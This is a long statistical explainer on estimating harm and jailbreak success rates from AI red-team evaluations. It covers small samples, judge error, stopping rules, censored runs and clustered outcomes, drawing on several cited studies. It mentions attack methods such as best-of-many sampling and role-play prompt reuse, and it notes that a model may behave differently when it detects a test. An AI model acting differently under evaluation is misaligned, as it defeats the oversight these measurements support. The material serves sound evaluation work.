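Safety testers often hope to see no harmful outputs at all. A system with a harm rate of p produces none in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a clean result, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by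 Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For ten trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound, a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, is 26%.

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts would put the upper bound on the harm rate at 0.57%. A system with a true harm rate of 0.1%, which is below that bound, would produce no harmful outputs on the same test 59% of the time. A clean result therefore makes rates above 0.57% implausible but gives little evidence about which lower rate is the true one.

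How much the result should change someone's mind depends on which rates they are comparing. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a system's harm rate is 1% or half that. After 520 harmless responses, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 43%. Kaur calculates how many prompts, all with harmless responses, different claims require:

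| Claim | Harm rate of 1% | Harm rate of 0.1% | Harm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate, compared with half of it, fall by a factor of ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Suites this small can rule out fairly common failures but not rare ones, and even a 0.01% rate may be too high for a catastrophic harm.

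Bias correction can't supply the missing information, because every correction starts from the same count. After 0 harms in 520 trials, the observed rate is 0 and Firth's estimate is 0.096%, whatever the true rate is. That estimate is almost ten times too high if the true rate is 0.01%, and about five times too low if it is 0.5%, a rate at which 520 trials would still produce no harms 7% of the time.

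Better attacks add information, as more trials do. Kaur describes a hypothetical red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless responses to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But a campaign that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence about whether a system is safe, however high its success rate. Kaur's campaign is a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the responses to earlier ones.

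Measuring these success rates requires reference systems. Kaur suggests testing the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and says almost no laboratory reports the result. The success rate against safe systems is even harder to measure. A clean result is also less informative than the calculation implies if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Rates that measure different things

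Even a large, unbiased sample can be used to estimate the wrong quantity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that published attack success rates often differ because they measure different things. The paper likens this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. The new attack generated 392 responses to each harmful request, eight at each of 49 settings, and selected the most promising one. The rival attack generated only one response per request. If a single response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The 89% is therefore close to a pass@392,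 while the 31% is a pass@1.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the new attack with 49 responses at each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance of at least one success rose with temperature, which controls how random the responses are. At higher temperatures, some requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, so repeated attempts were more likely to succeed at least once. Other requests worked less often, which kept the average about the same. In another experiment, they repeated unmodified harmful requests 50 times at a high temperature and succeeded on 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

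Evaluators who kept the result of every attempt can use the unbiased pass@k estimator to compare two attacks at the same k. Published averages are rarely enough for this. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers don't explain clearly how they calculated their success rates.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is another source of error. If it recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, the reported rate averages

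tp + f(1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second. When harms are rare, most reported successes can be false positives. With a true rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the reported rate would be about 1.1%, even if the judge caught every real success.

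More trials do not reduce this error, and neither do the small-sample corrections, because they treat the recorded successes as correct. An evaluator who has measured t and f for each system can correct for the error by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing the result by t − f. In the example, this gives 50% for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

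Correction formulas don't help if the test requests are unsuitable. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answers to only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. An evaluator learns little about safety from a high success rate on such requests, however precise the estimate.

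## What changes when testing stops at the first success or at a time limit?

Suppose two evaluators each record nine failures followed by one success. The first had planned ten attempts, while the second had planned to continue until something worked. If p is the success rate, this sequence has probability p(1 − p)⁹ under both plans, so both MLEs are 1/10. The first evaluator's estimator is unbiased, as with any fixed number of trials, but the second's is far too high on average. Bias is an average over all the results an evaluation could have produced, and those depend on when testing would have stopped. (A Bayesian analysis that starts from the same prior gives both evaluators the same answer, because it uses only the likelihood.)

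### Stopping at the first success

If the first success comes on attempt N, the MLE is 1/N. Its average over repeated campaigns is

E[1/N] = Σₙ (1/n) · p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = p/(1 − p) · Σₙ (1 − p)ⁿ/n = −p ln p/(1 − p)

When the true rate is 10%, the average estimate is 25.6%, more than twice the true rate. One campaign in ten succeeds on its first attempt and gives an estimate of 100%. Those campaigns alone contribute 10 percentage points to the average, as much as the true rate itself. The relative error grows as successes become rarer, with the average estimate reaching 4.7 times the true rate when that rate is 1% and 6.9 times when it is 0.1%.

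Limiting the number of attempts barely reduces the bias. If evaluators stop a campaign after ten failed attempts and record a rate of zero, the average estimate is still 0.235. If they publish only the campaigns that succeeded, the average published estimate is 0.36.

N, however, is an unbiased estimate of 1/p, the expected number of attempts per success. No unbiased estimator of 1/p exists when the number of trials is fixed. An evaluator who mainly wants to know how many attempts a success takes therefore has a good reason to test until one occurs.

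### Corrections based on one success

If the first success comes on attempt 10, the parametric bootstrap simulates campaigns with a success rate of 0.1, each running until its first success. The simulated estimates average 0.256, so the estimated bias is 0.156 and the corrected rate is −0.056, which is impossible for a probability. The corrected rate is negative whenever the first success comes on the fifth attempt or later.

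The first-order bias is p(1 − p), so the Cox-Snell correction changes the estimate from 1/N to 1/N². For N = 10 this gives 0.01, which is a possible success rate. But when the true rate is 0.1, the corrected estimates still average 0.144.

An exactly unbiased estimator does exist. Call it h(N). Its average must equal p for every possible p:

Σₙ h(n) p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = p

Dividing by p leaves a power series in (1 − p) that must equal 1 for every p. The only solution is h(1) = 1 and h(n) = 0 for every other n, so the only unbiased estimator is 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise. A first success on attempt 2 and a first success on attempt 2,000 both give an estimate of zero, even though any success shows that the true rate is above zero.

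The MSE doesn't show the problem either, because an estimator can do well on average and still give an absurd estimate for the data at hand. At a true rate of 0.1, the root mean squared error is 0.30 for this estimator and 0.32 for the MLE. The two are close because most of the error in both comes from campaigns that succeed on the first attempt.

The unbiased estimator becomes useful when averaged over many tasks, because the average is the share of tasks solved on the first attempt. Averaging 1/N over the tasks would not remove the bias.

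For a single campaign, the log scale gives a more sensible estimate. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, derives an unbiased estimator of ln p, the log of the success rate, for tests that stop after two or more successes. The formula also holds for tests that stop at the first success. If that success comes on attempt N, the estimate is −(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(N − 1)). For N = 10 this is −2.83, which corresponds to a success rate of 5.9%. After conversion back to probabilities, however, the estimates average about 20% when the true rate is 10%.

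### Waiting for more successes

Inverse sampling means testing until a chosen number of successes, r, has occurred. Haldane studied it in 1945. According to *Confidence intervals, prediction intervals and tolerance intervals for negative binomial distributions*, he noted that it could ensure enough cases in studies of rare diseases.

If the r-th success comes on attempt N, the MLE is r/N, and Haldane's estimator is

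(r − 1)/(N − 1)

With 5 successes in 50 attempts, the MLE is 0.10 and Haldane's estimate is 4/49 = 0.082. The last attempt is bound to be a success, because testing stops there, so the estimator leaves it out. To prove that the result is unbiased, multiply each possible value by its probability:

Σₙ (r − 1)/(n − 1) · C(n − 1, r − 1) pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ = p · Σₙ C(n − 2, r − 2) pʳ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ = p

The last sum is 1 because it adds the probabilities of every possible number of tests needed to reach r − 1 successes. The proof requires r ≥ 2. Firth's method, applied to p, gives exactly the same estimator.

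For a true rate of 0.1, exact calculations give:

| Successes before stopping | Average number of attempts | Average MLE | Standard error of the unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.165 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.121 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.110 | 0.033 |

When testing stops at the fifth success, the choice of correction hardly matters. If the fifth success comes on the 50th attempt, the bootstrap gives 0.079 and the Cox-Snell correction gives 0.082. If the evaluator had planned 50 attempts from the start, the right estimate would be the uncorrected 0.10.

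Inverse sampling also limits the relative error. A bound that Mendo quotes implies that the standard error of Haldane's estimator is less than p/√(r − 2) for any true rate p. Stopping at 27 successes therefore guarantees a standard error below 20% of the true rate, which no fixed number of trials can do for every p. But the number of attempts is unpredictable and can be very large. Reaching 27 successes takes an average of 270 attempts if the true rate is 10%, and 27,000 if it is 0.1%.

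Mendo uses the same idea to estimate log-odds, which have no unbiased estimator with a fixed number of trials. The evaluator runs one batch of attempts until r successes and a separate batch until r failures. If the batches take N₁ and N₂ attempts, the estimate is (1 + ½ + … + 1/(N₂ − 1)) − (1 + ½ + … + 1/(N₁ − 1)). With r = 5, N₁ = 50 and N₂ = 6, this gives log-odds of −2.20, which correspond to a success rate of about 10%.

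### Fixed hours or a fixed number of successes

The stopping rule matters in the same way when the data are times. In the running example, each of the five red-teamers stopped at their first success, so the number of successes was fixed and the total of 30 hours was random. The estimator that gave the rate of 5/30 = 0.167 per hour is 25% too high on average under this rule.

Suppose instead that the team had scheduled exactly 30 hours of testing, with testers starting afresh after each success, and had again seen five successes. The likelihood is still λ⁵e^(−30λ) and the MLE is still 0.167. But the number of successes in 30 hours averages 30λ, so the MLE, successes divided by hours, is unbiased and needs no correction.

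A bootstrap must therefore copy the actual stopping rule. For the 30-hour plan, it should simulate the number of successes in 30 hours, which gives an estimated bias of zero. Simulating five complete attack times instead would wrongly reduce the rate to 0.125. It is more serious to simulate a fixed number of trials when testing actually stopped at the first success. After nine failures and a success, simulating ten fixed trials gives an estimated bias of zero, while simulating until the first success gives 0.156. The Cox-Snell correction must also use the actual stopping rule, because the expected values in its formula depend on it.

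Stopping rules are often vague. A team may stop because the week is over or because the lead tester is satisfied. If nobody wrote down the rule, the evaluator can repeat the correction under two or three plausible rules and report how much the corrected estimate changes.

### Runs that reach the time limit

Many evaluations stop each run at its first success or at a limit, whichever comes first. Statisticians call a run that reaches the limit right-censored, because the evaluator knows only that its success would have come later. For example, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that reach step 20 without making such a claim as censored.

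For a run that succeeded, the likelihood uses the density at the time of success. For a run that ended without success, it uses the probability of lasting at least that long without succeeding. *The Inverse Weighted Lindley Distribution* (Ramos, Louzada and colleagues, 2018) gives this likelihood for censoring times that vary at random, with fixed time limits and fixed numbers of successes as special cases.

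Suppose the five red-teamers had worked under an eight-hour limit. The times of 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours would be unchanged, but the fifth tester would have stopped at 8 hours without a success. The likelihood is λ⁴e^(−20λ), so the MLE is 4 successes divided by 20 hours, or 0.2 per hour. Mistakenly dropping the unfinished run (4/12 = 0.33) or counting it as a success (5/20 = 0.25) would make the system look easier to attack.

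The correct MLE is still biased. At a true rate of 0.2 per hour, this design gives estimates that are 20% too high on average, so the bootstrap corrects an estimate of 0.2 to 0.16. A bootstrap that lets every simulated tester continue until they succeed gives 0.15.

A simpler option is to report the average time spent within the limit, known as the restricted mean. Here it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 8)/5 = 4 hours. If everyone has the same limit, this is a plain average and therefore unbiased, whatever the distribution of attack times. It doesn't depend on what would have happened after eight hours. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports the same kind of average over its 20 steps.

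If no run succeeds, the estimated rate is zero and the average time or cost has no finite estimate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, gives a lower limit instead. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 12 of the 20 combinations of four models and five areas of harm, and for these the report puts the cost above $14,200 with 95% confidence. This limit applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and every dollar spent had the same chance of success, one attacker in ten would succeed within about $1,500.

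All these methods assume that the limit is unrelated to how close a run was to succeeding. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies the number of responses a model generates before the first unsafe one. Its method can give some prompts a larger budget than others, but it must set each budget before sampling begins, because changing a budget in light of the responses would invalidate the guarantee. A red team breaks this rule if it abandons runs that look hopeless and extends those that look promising. The abandoned runs would have taken unusually long, so treating them as ordinary censored runs makes the estimated rate too high.

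Davidov and colleagues also calculate a lower bound that a new prompt's time should exceed with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They do this instead of estimating the time itself because censoring could bias a regression. The bound remains valid even if successive responses to the same prompt depend on each other.

### Time limits and the Weibull shape

Censoring does more damage when the model has a shape parameter. Makalic and Schmidt extended their Weibull correction to runs with a common time limit. The bias of the estimated shape is approximately

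k · f(u)/n

where k is the true shape, n is the number of runs and u is the expected share of runs that succeed before the limit. Without a limit, f is the familiar 1.38. It is about 1.86 when half the runs succeed and 3.83 when a quarter do. For small u, f is close to 1/u, so the relative bias is roughly one divided by the expected number of successes. Adding runs that nearly all reach the limit does little to reduce it.

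These values include a term that the printed formula omits because it treats u as fixed, although u changes with the shape and scale. When a quarter of the runs succeed, the printed formula gives 7.5 instead of 3.83. The paper's worked example agrees with 3.83. It uses 20 people from a study of 432 released prisoners, and 5 of the 20 returned to crime within the 52-week limit. The estimated shape from these 20 people is 1.72, which the correction reduces to 1.72 × (1 − 3.83/20) = 1.39. The MLE of the shape from all 432 people is 1.37. One subsample could come this close by luck, but the simulations also support the correction.

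With 20 runs, a true shape of 1 and 30% of runs expected to succeed, the correction reduced the average error from 0.231 to 0.001 and the MSE from 0.756 to 0.337. The paper also lists results for 10 runs, but these are probably mislabelled. They are nearly identical to the results for 20 runs, although the bias should be about twice as large with only three expected successes.

The simulations also left out datasets with fewer than two successes, which make up less than 1% of datasets with 20 runs but about 15% of those with ten. The correction may therefore be unusable for a small red-team exercise with a tight time limit. But the uncorrected shape estimate exaggerates how much an attacker's chances improve with persistence.

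### Reported times to a first jailbreak

Published times are usually one number per model, as in AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with more than 7 hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports about 5 hours for biological misuse requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives "about six hours" for what appears to be the same result.

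If a red team finds its first jailbreak after six hours, that result proves that a jailbreak exists and that this team could find it with that much effort, which may be enough for a safety decision. It is much weaker evidence of how long the next attack would take. If the chance of success per hour is constant, six hours is an unbiased estimate of the average time to success, but its standard error is as large as the true average. Six hours would fall within the middle 90% of possible results for any true average between 2 and 117 hours.

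Single times are also a weak basis for ranking models. If one model takes four times as long to jailbreak as another on average, then under the same constant-rate assumption, comparing one time from each would rank them wrongly one time in five. Larger gaps, such as the factor of 30 between Davies's two times, are more informative. That difference is also likely to be real given AISI's explanation that some safeguards specifically target biological misuse.

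No bias correction can make up for having only one recorded time. A better design is to give several testers the same time limit and publish every run, including the unfinished ones. The reported hours must include everyone's work, because six hours from one expert and six hours from a team of five are different amounts of testing.

Automation can provide much more testing time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. If a developer fixes the number of hours in advance and the search succeeds at a constant rate, the number of separate jailbreaks found per GPU hour is an unbiased estimate of that rate.

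Another approach is to record a time to first success for each of many harmful requests. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures this time as the number of strategies an agent resists before one succeeds. It models the chance that the next strategy works, given that the earlier ones failed. Each request has its own baseline, so differences in difficulty between requests don't distort the comparison between languages. The model estimates how much using a given language instead of English multiplies the risk, without assuming that the risk stays constant from one strategy to the next.

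## What if the outcomes are not independent draws?

Most of the calculations so far assume that knowing one outcome doesn't help to predict another, but in AI evaluations it often does. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, because the task is just as hard the second time. A group of related outcomes like these is called a cluster.

Clustering leaves an ordinary average unbiased, as long as the size of each cluster doesn't depend on the results. But it makes the average noisier, and the extra noise adds bias to any curved function of the average. A correction derived for independent draws doesn't remove this added bias.

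### Where dependence comes from

Repeated attempts at the same task are the most obvious cluster. Different tasks can also resemble each other. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families. Kaur notes that the prompts in safety benchmarks often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. A model that refuses one prompt will therefore probably refuse its close variants.

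Attacks by the same tester draw on the same skill and ideas. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 people from regional South Korean universities tried to elicit stereotypes about such universities from chatbots. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they made 82 attacks and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. Most struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success. They then reused prompts that had worked, changing only the role or setting. Five of one participant's eight attacks were variations on the same kind of role-play.

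The testers weren't fully independent of each other either, because most of them worked from the same set of prompt templates. Treating each tester as a cluster would not account for this dependence between testers.

Adaptive campaigns are the extreme case of dependence, because a whole campaign counts as one trial. According to Kaur, a second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. A bootstrap that simulates a hundred independent prompts would therefore describe a different experiment, and the variation between campaigns can't be estimated from a single campaign.

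### The design effect

Suppose n outcomes fall into clusters of m. Each outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var(x̄) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, D. Dividing n by D gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outcomes that would give an equally precise mean. With clusters of 10 and ρ = 0.1, D is 1.9, so 100 outcomes have an effective sample size of about 53. If cluster sizes vary, m should be the cluster size averaged over outcomes, which is larger than the average over clusters. For one cluster of 1 and one of 9, m is (1² + 9²)/10 = 8.2, while the average over clusters is 5.

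Kim and colleagues' testers made 4.1 attacks each on average. If ρ were 0.1, their 82 attacks would give no more information than 63 independent ones, and if it were 0.5, no more than 32.

Adding outcomes to existing clusters soon helps very little. As m grows, the effective size of one cluster approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand attempts at one task are worth fewer than two independent outcomes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found this effect in AI judges that rated each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

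### Why an ordinary bootstrap removes too little bias

The curvature approximation says that the bias of g(x̄) is about ½ g″(μ) Var(x̄). With clustering, this becomes

½ g″(μ) · Dσ²/n

A bootstrap that simulates independent outcomes reproduces only the variance σ²/n, so it estimates the bias as

½ g″(μ) · σ²/n

The bootstrap therefore removes only about 1/D of the curvature bias. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, it removes about half. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.8, as might happen with eight attempts at each task, D is 6.6 and it removes about 15%.

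The square of a success rate allows an exact check, because its bias equals the variance of the rate. The square is the probability that two attempts at different, randomly chosen tasks both succeed. For a true success rate of 0.3 and ten clusters, the biases as percentages of the true value of 0.09 are:

| Design | D | Bias of the estimate | Bias that an ordinary bootstrap finds | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
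| Ten outcomes per cluster, ρ = 0.1 | 1.9 | +4.4% | +2.3% | +2.1% |
| Eight outcomes per cluster, ρ = 0.8 | 6.6 | +19.3% | +2.7% | +16.6% |

The Cox-Snell correction has the same problem if its likelihood treats the outcomes as independent. In the earlier example, every attack time was recorded twice, so m = 2, ρ = 1 and D = 2, and the formula subtracted half of what it should have.

In models with several parameters, the curvature part of the bias depends on the whole covariance matrix of the estimates, as in the general formula that Benussi and colleagues use. The 1/D rule therefore holds only if clustering inflates every entry of the matrix by the same factor, which it often doesn't. For example, if every tester tries two attack methods equally often, a tester's overall skill cancels out of the difference between the methods. The variance of that difference is 1 − ρ times what it would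 be under independence, so an ordinary bootstrap overestimates the bias instead of underestimating it.

The same factor, 1 − ρ, applies to an overall success rate if the evaluator cares only about the particular tasks in the benchmark. Differences in difficulty between tasks then add no error, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same tasks. With ρ = 0.8, a bootstrap that pools all the outcomes would overestimate the curvature bias by a factor of five. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to measure success on these tasks alone or to treat them as a sample from a wider population. Claims about an AI system's general ability require treating the tasks as a sample, and the rest of this section does so unless otherwise stated.

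### Pooling tasks of unequal difficulty

Clusters also create an error that more data can't remove. Suppose a system never solves half the tasks in a benchmark and solves each of the others 20% of the time. The pooled success rate is 0.1, which implies a pass@5 of 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. The true average is

½ · 0 + ½ · (1 − 0.8⁵) = 0.34

The pooled figure is too high because repeated attempts never help with the impossible tasks. The curvature formula also gives the size of this error if we replace the variance of the mean with the variance of the success rate between tasks, here 0.01. The second derivative of pass@5 at 0.1 is −14.6, and half of −14.6 × 0.01 is −0.073, which matches the drop from 0.41 to 0.34.

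The variance between tasks doesn't shrink as the evaluation grows, so the error doesn't shrink either. With 20 tasks drawn from such a population and ten attempts at each, the pooled estimate of pass@5 also has a small-sample bias of about −0.007. A bootstrap would correct part of that bias by raising the estimate, but the estimate is already too high, so the correction would move it further from the true value.

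The solution is to apply the unbiased pass@k estimator to each task separately and average the results. Clustering by task then affects only the standard error.

### How strong the dependence is in practice

Nguyen and Fithian examined repeated runs of the same AI system on the same METR task. In 83% of these sets of runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The expected share would be about 60% if the runs were independent, with success rates given by the usual curve based on human completion time.

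When repeated runs of the same task all succeed or all fail, that is a sensitive sign of correlation. Four independent runs with a 50% success rate have the same outcome 12.5% of the time. If the success rate varies between tasks according to a beta distribution with the same average and ρ = 0.5, four runs of a task have the same outcome 55% of the time.

Most of the excess could come from tasks that are easier or harder for AI than expected from their human completion time. It could also come from temporary conditions shared by runs started together, such as a broken tool. Zhao tested this second explanation by comparing pairs of METR runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. The extra correlation within batches was −0.04 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.09) in METR's newer dataset and 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) in the older one. But in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1,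 the test detected the effect only 5% to 13% of the time.

The per-task pass@k estimator remains unbiased if runs share only the task's difficulty. If they also share the conditions of one afternoon, it estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts made that afternoon, which is lower than the chance in k attempts spread over different days.

Outcomes on other benchmarks are similarly correlated. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times per question. They found ρ between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. At ρ = 0.30, 64 attempts at a question give about as much information as three independent outcomes, and at ρ = 0.77 they give about as much as 1.3.

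Even so, one of the paper's formulas for the standard error of overall accuracy divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. For 50 questions with 64 runs each and ρ = 0.6, that would make the standard error about six times too small if the questions are a sample. A later formula in the paper avoids this problem by separating the variance between questions from the variance between runs.

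In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek compared statistical models with and without extra variation between runs on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and Toolathlon (an agent benchmark). Including the extra variation markedly improved the fit on both. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but the standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

A 2023 safety result shows why reports need to state whether they count prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Kaur points out that the model produced five responses to each prompt, so the evaluation scored 1,640 responses but reported the result by prompt.

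The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The card doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive responses. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were bad, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. That is far above the overall rate, so responses to the same prompt were clearly correlated.

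### Simulating clustered data

A parametric bootstrap can correct for clustering if its model includes the clusters. For successes and failures, the simplest choice is the beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. If the average rate is μ, the algorithm is:

1. Estimate μ and ρ from the data.
2. For each cluster, draw a success rate from a beta distribution with parameters μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ.
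3. Simulate the cluster's outcomes at that rate, keeping its original size.
4. Recalculate the estimate, repeat many times, and subtract the estimated bias as usual.

The number of successes in a cluster then has variance mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where the factor in brackets is the design effect. If ρ were known, this bootstrap would leave a bias of 0.1% in the first design and 1.6% in the second in the earlier check with the squared success rate.

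Kaur warns that keeping the ordinary binomial model and replacing n with the effective sample size is only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes the variance and not the whole distribution. Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts, ten from each of 52 templates, with a harm rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1. The probability of seeing no harm is 0.5% under independence and 2.6% under the beta-binomial model. The approximation gives 6.4%, which overstates how often a system with this harm rate would pass.

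The beta-binomial model has only one level of clusters. When there are several levels, a random-effects model can give each family, task and tester its own random shift in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian fitted such a model to METR's data by maximum likelihood. Each task's difficulty depends on its human completion time, a shift shared by its family and a shift of its own. A beta-binomial layer then allows for correlation between runs of one AI system on one task. A bootstrap would simulate these levels in order, from families down to runs.

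The simulated clusters are only as realistic as the model. A single value of ρ may be too simple if runs agree more on some tasks than on others. In the model Zhao uses for METR's data, the correlation between two runs of a task rises with the task's length. Models of this type also usually assume that each tester's skill is constant, but Kim and colleagues' testers improved over time.

### Resampling whole clusters

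Another approach is to resample whole clusters with replacement, keeping all the outcomes in each. This preserves any dependence within clusters without modelling it. Zhao applied this to METR's data by drawing 1,000 samples of task families. Each AI system had 63 to 79 families in the newer dataset but only 5 to 49 in the older one.

Each resampled cluster must be large enough to include all the outcomes that depend on one another. Resampling individual tasks would treat two tasks from the same family as independent, and resampling individual runs would also ignore which runs share a task.

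*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, resamples its 16 design tasks and 10 reimplementation tasks with replacement, then resamples the three runs within each task. For comparison, it also keeps the tasks fixed and resamples only the runs, which gives a 95% interval from 0.305 to 0.326 for the overall score. That interval is narrow because it only reflects how much the score would vary if the same 26 tasks were run again, so it doesn't show how well the agents would do on new tasks.

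Resampling both tasks and runs slightly overstates the variance. A task's average score already contains the random variation of its runs, and resampling the runs adds some of that variation again. With ρ = 0.5 and three runs per task, the variance is about 17% too high. Resampling whole tasks and leaving their runs unchanged avoids this.

With few clusters, resampling underestimates the curvature bias. For J clusters of equal size, the variance of the resampled mean is on average only (J − 1)/J of the true variance. The bootstrap therefore recovers on average about 80% of the bias with five clusters and 95% with 20. The estimate from any one dataset can be much further off, because it is hard to tell from five clusters how much clusters vary in general.

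### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model has levels like those of a random-effects model, but it adds a prior distribution for every unknown quantity, including the variation between clusters. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework and software for AI evaluations, intended partly for those with fewer than 20 data points.

These models estimate each cluster's success rate partly from the other clusters (partial pooling). In the beta-binomial case with known μ and ρ, the weight on a cluster's own success rate is mρ/D. With ten attempts per task and ρ = 0.1, this weight is 53%. If the average success rate is 30%, a task with no successes gets an estimate of 14% instead of zero. These estimates are deliberately biased towards the average, but they have a lower MSE across many tasks.

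The model can also account for the curvature of the pass@5 formula without a separate correction. It gives a distribution of plausible success rates for the task instead of a single rate, and the evaluator calculates pass@5 for each and averages the results. Here this gives 0.50, while putting the single estimate of 14% into the formula gives 0.54.

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that the framework handled GAIA tasks that systems had always or never solved. A beta-binomial model also fitted those data better than a binomial one.

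The results depend on the priors, most strongly when there are few clusters. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates in two domains, estimated at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. But the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2, so a gap this large is very unlikely under that prior.

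The 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers outweighed the prior in estimating the two success rates. With only ten answers per domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates much closer together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating from the priors before fitting, to check whether they imply reasonable results. Repeating the analysis with a wider prior is also worthwhile.

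### How many clusters are enough?

All these methods require an estimate of how much clusters differ, and adding attempts to the same few clusters provides little information about that. Maximum likelihood also tends to underestimate the differences because it measures them from the clusters' own average, which is closer to the clusters than the true average is. The estimated correlation is then too low, so even a bootstrap with the right model removes too little bias.

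For normally distributed scores, ten per cluster and a true ρ of 0.1, standard formulas give:

| Clusters | Datasets in which ρ is estimated as zero | Average error of the estimated variance between clusters | Typical error of the variance from cluster resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | −25% | 71% |
| 10 | 15% | −15% | 47% |
| 20 | 4% | −9% | 32% |
| 50 | 0.1% | −4% | 20% |

With five clusters, the estimated ρ is zero in a third of the datasets, and the beta-binomial bootstrap then becomes an ordinary binomial one. With 20 clusters, zero estimates are uncommon, but the size of the correction is still quite uncertain.

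Maximum-likelihood estimates in beta-binomial regression can also fall at the edge of the possible range, such as at zero. Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori (2020) fitted such a model to data on up to 58 litters of rats in *Efficient implementation of median bias reduction with applications to general regression models*. They found that both Firth's method and median bias reduction solve this problem.

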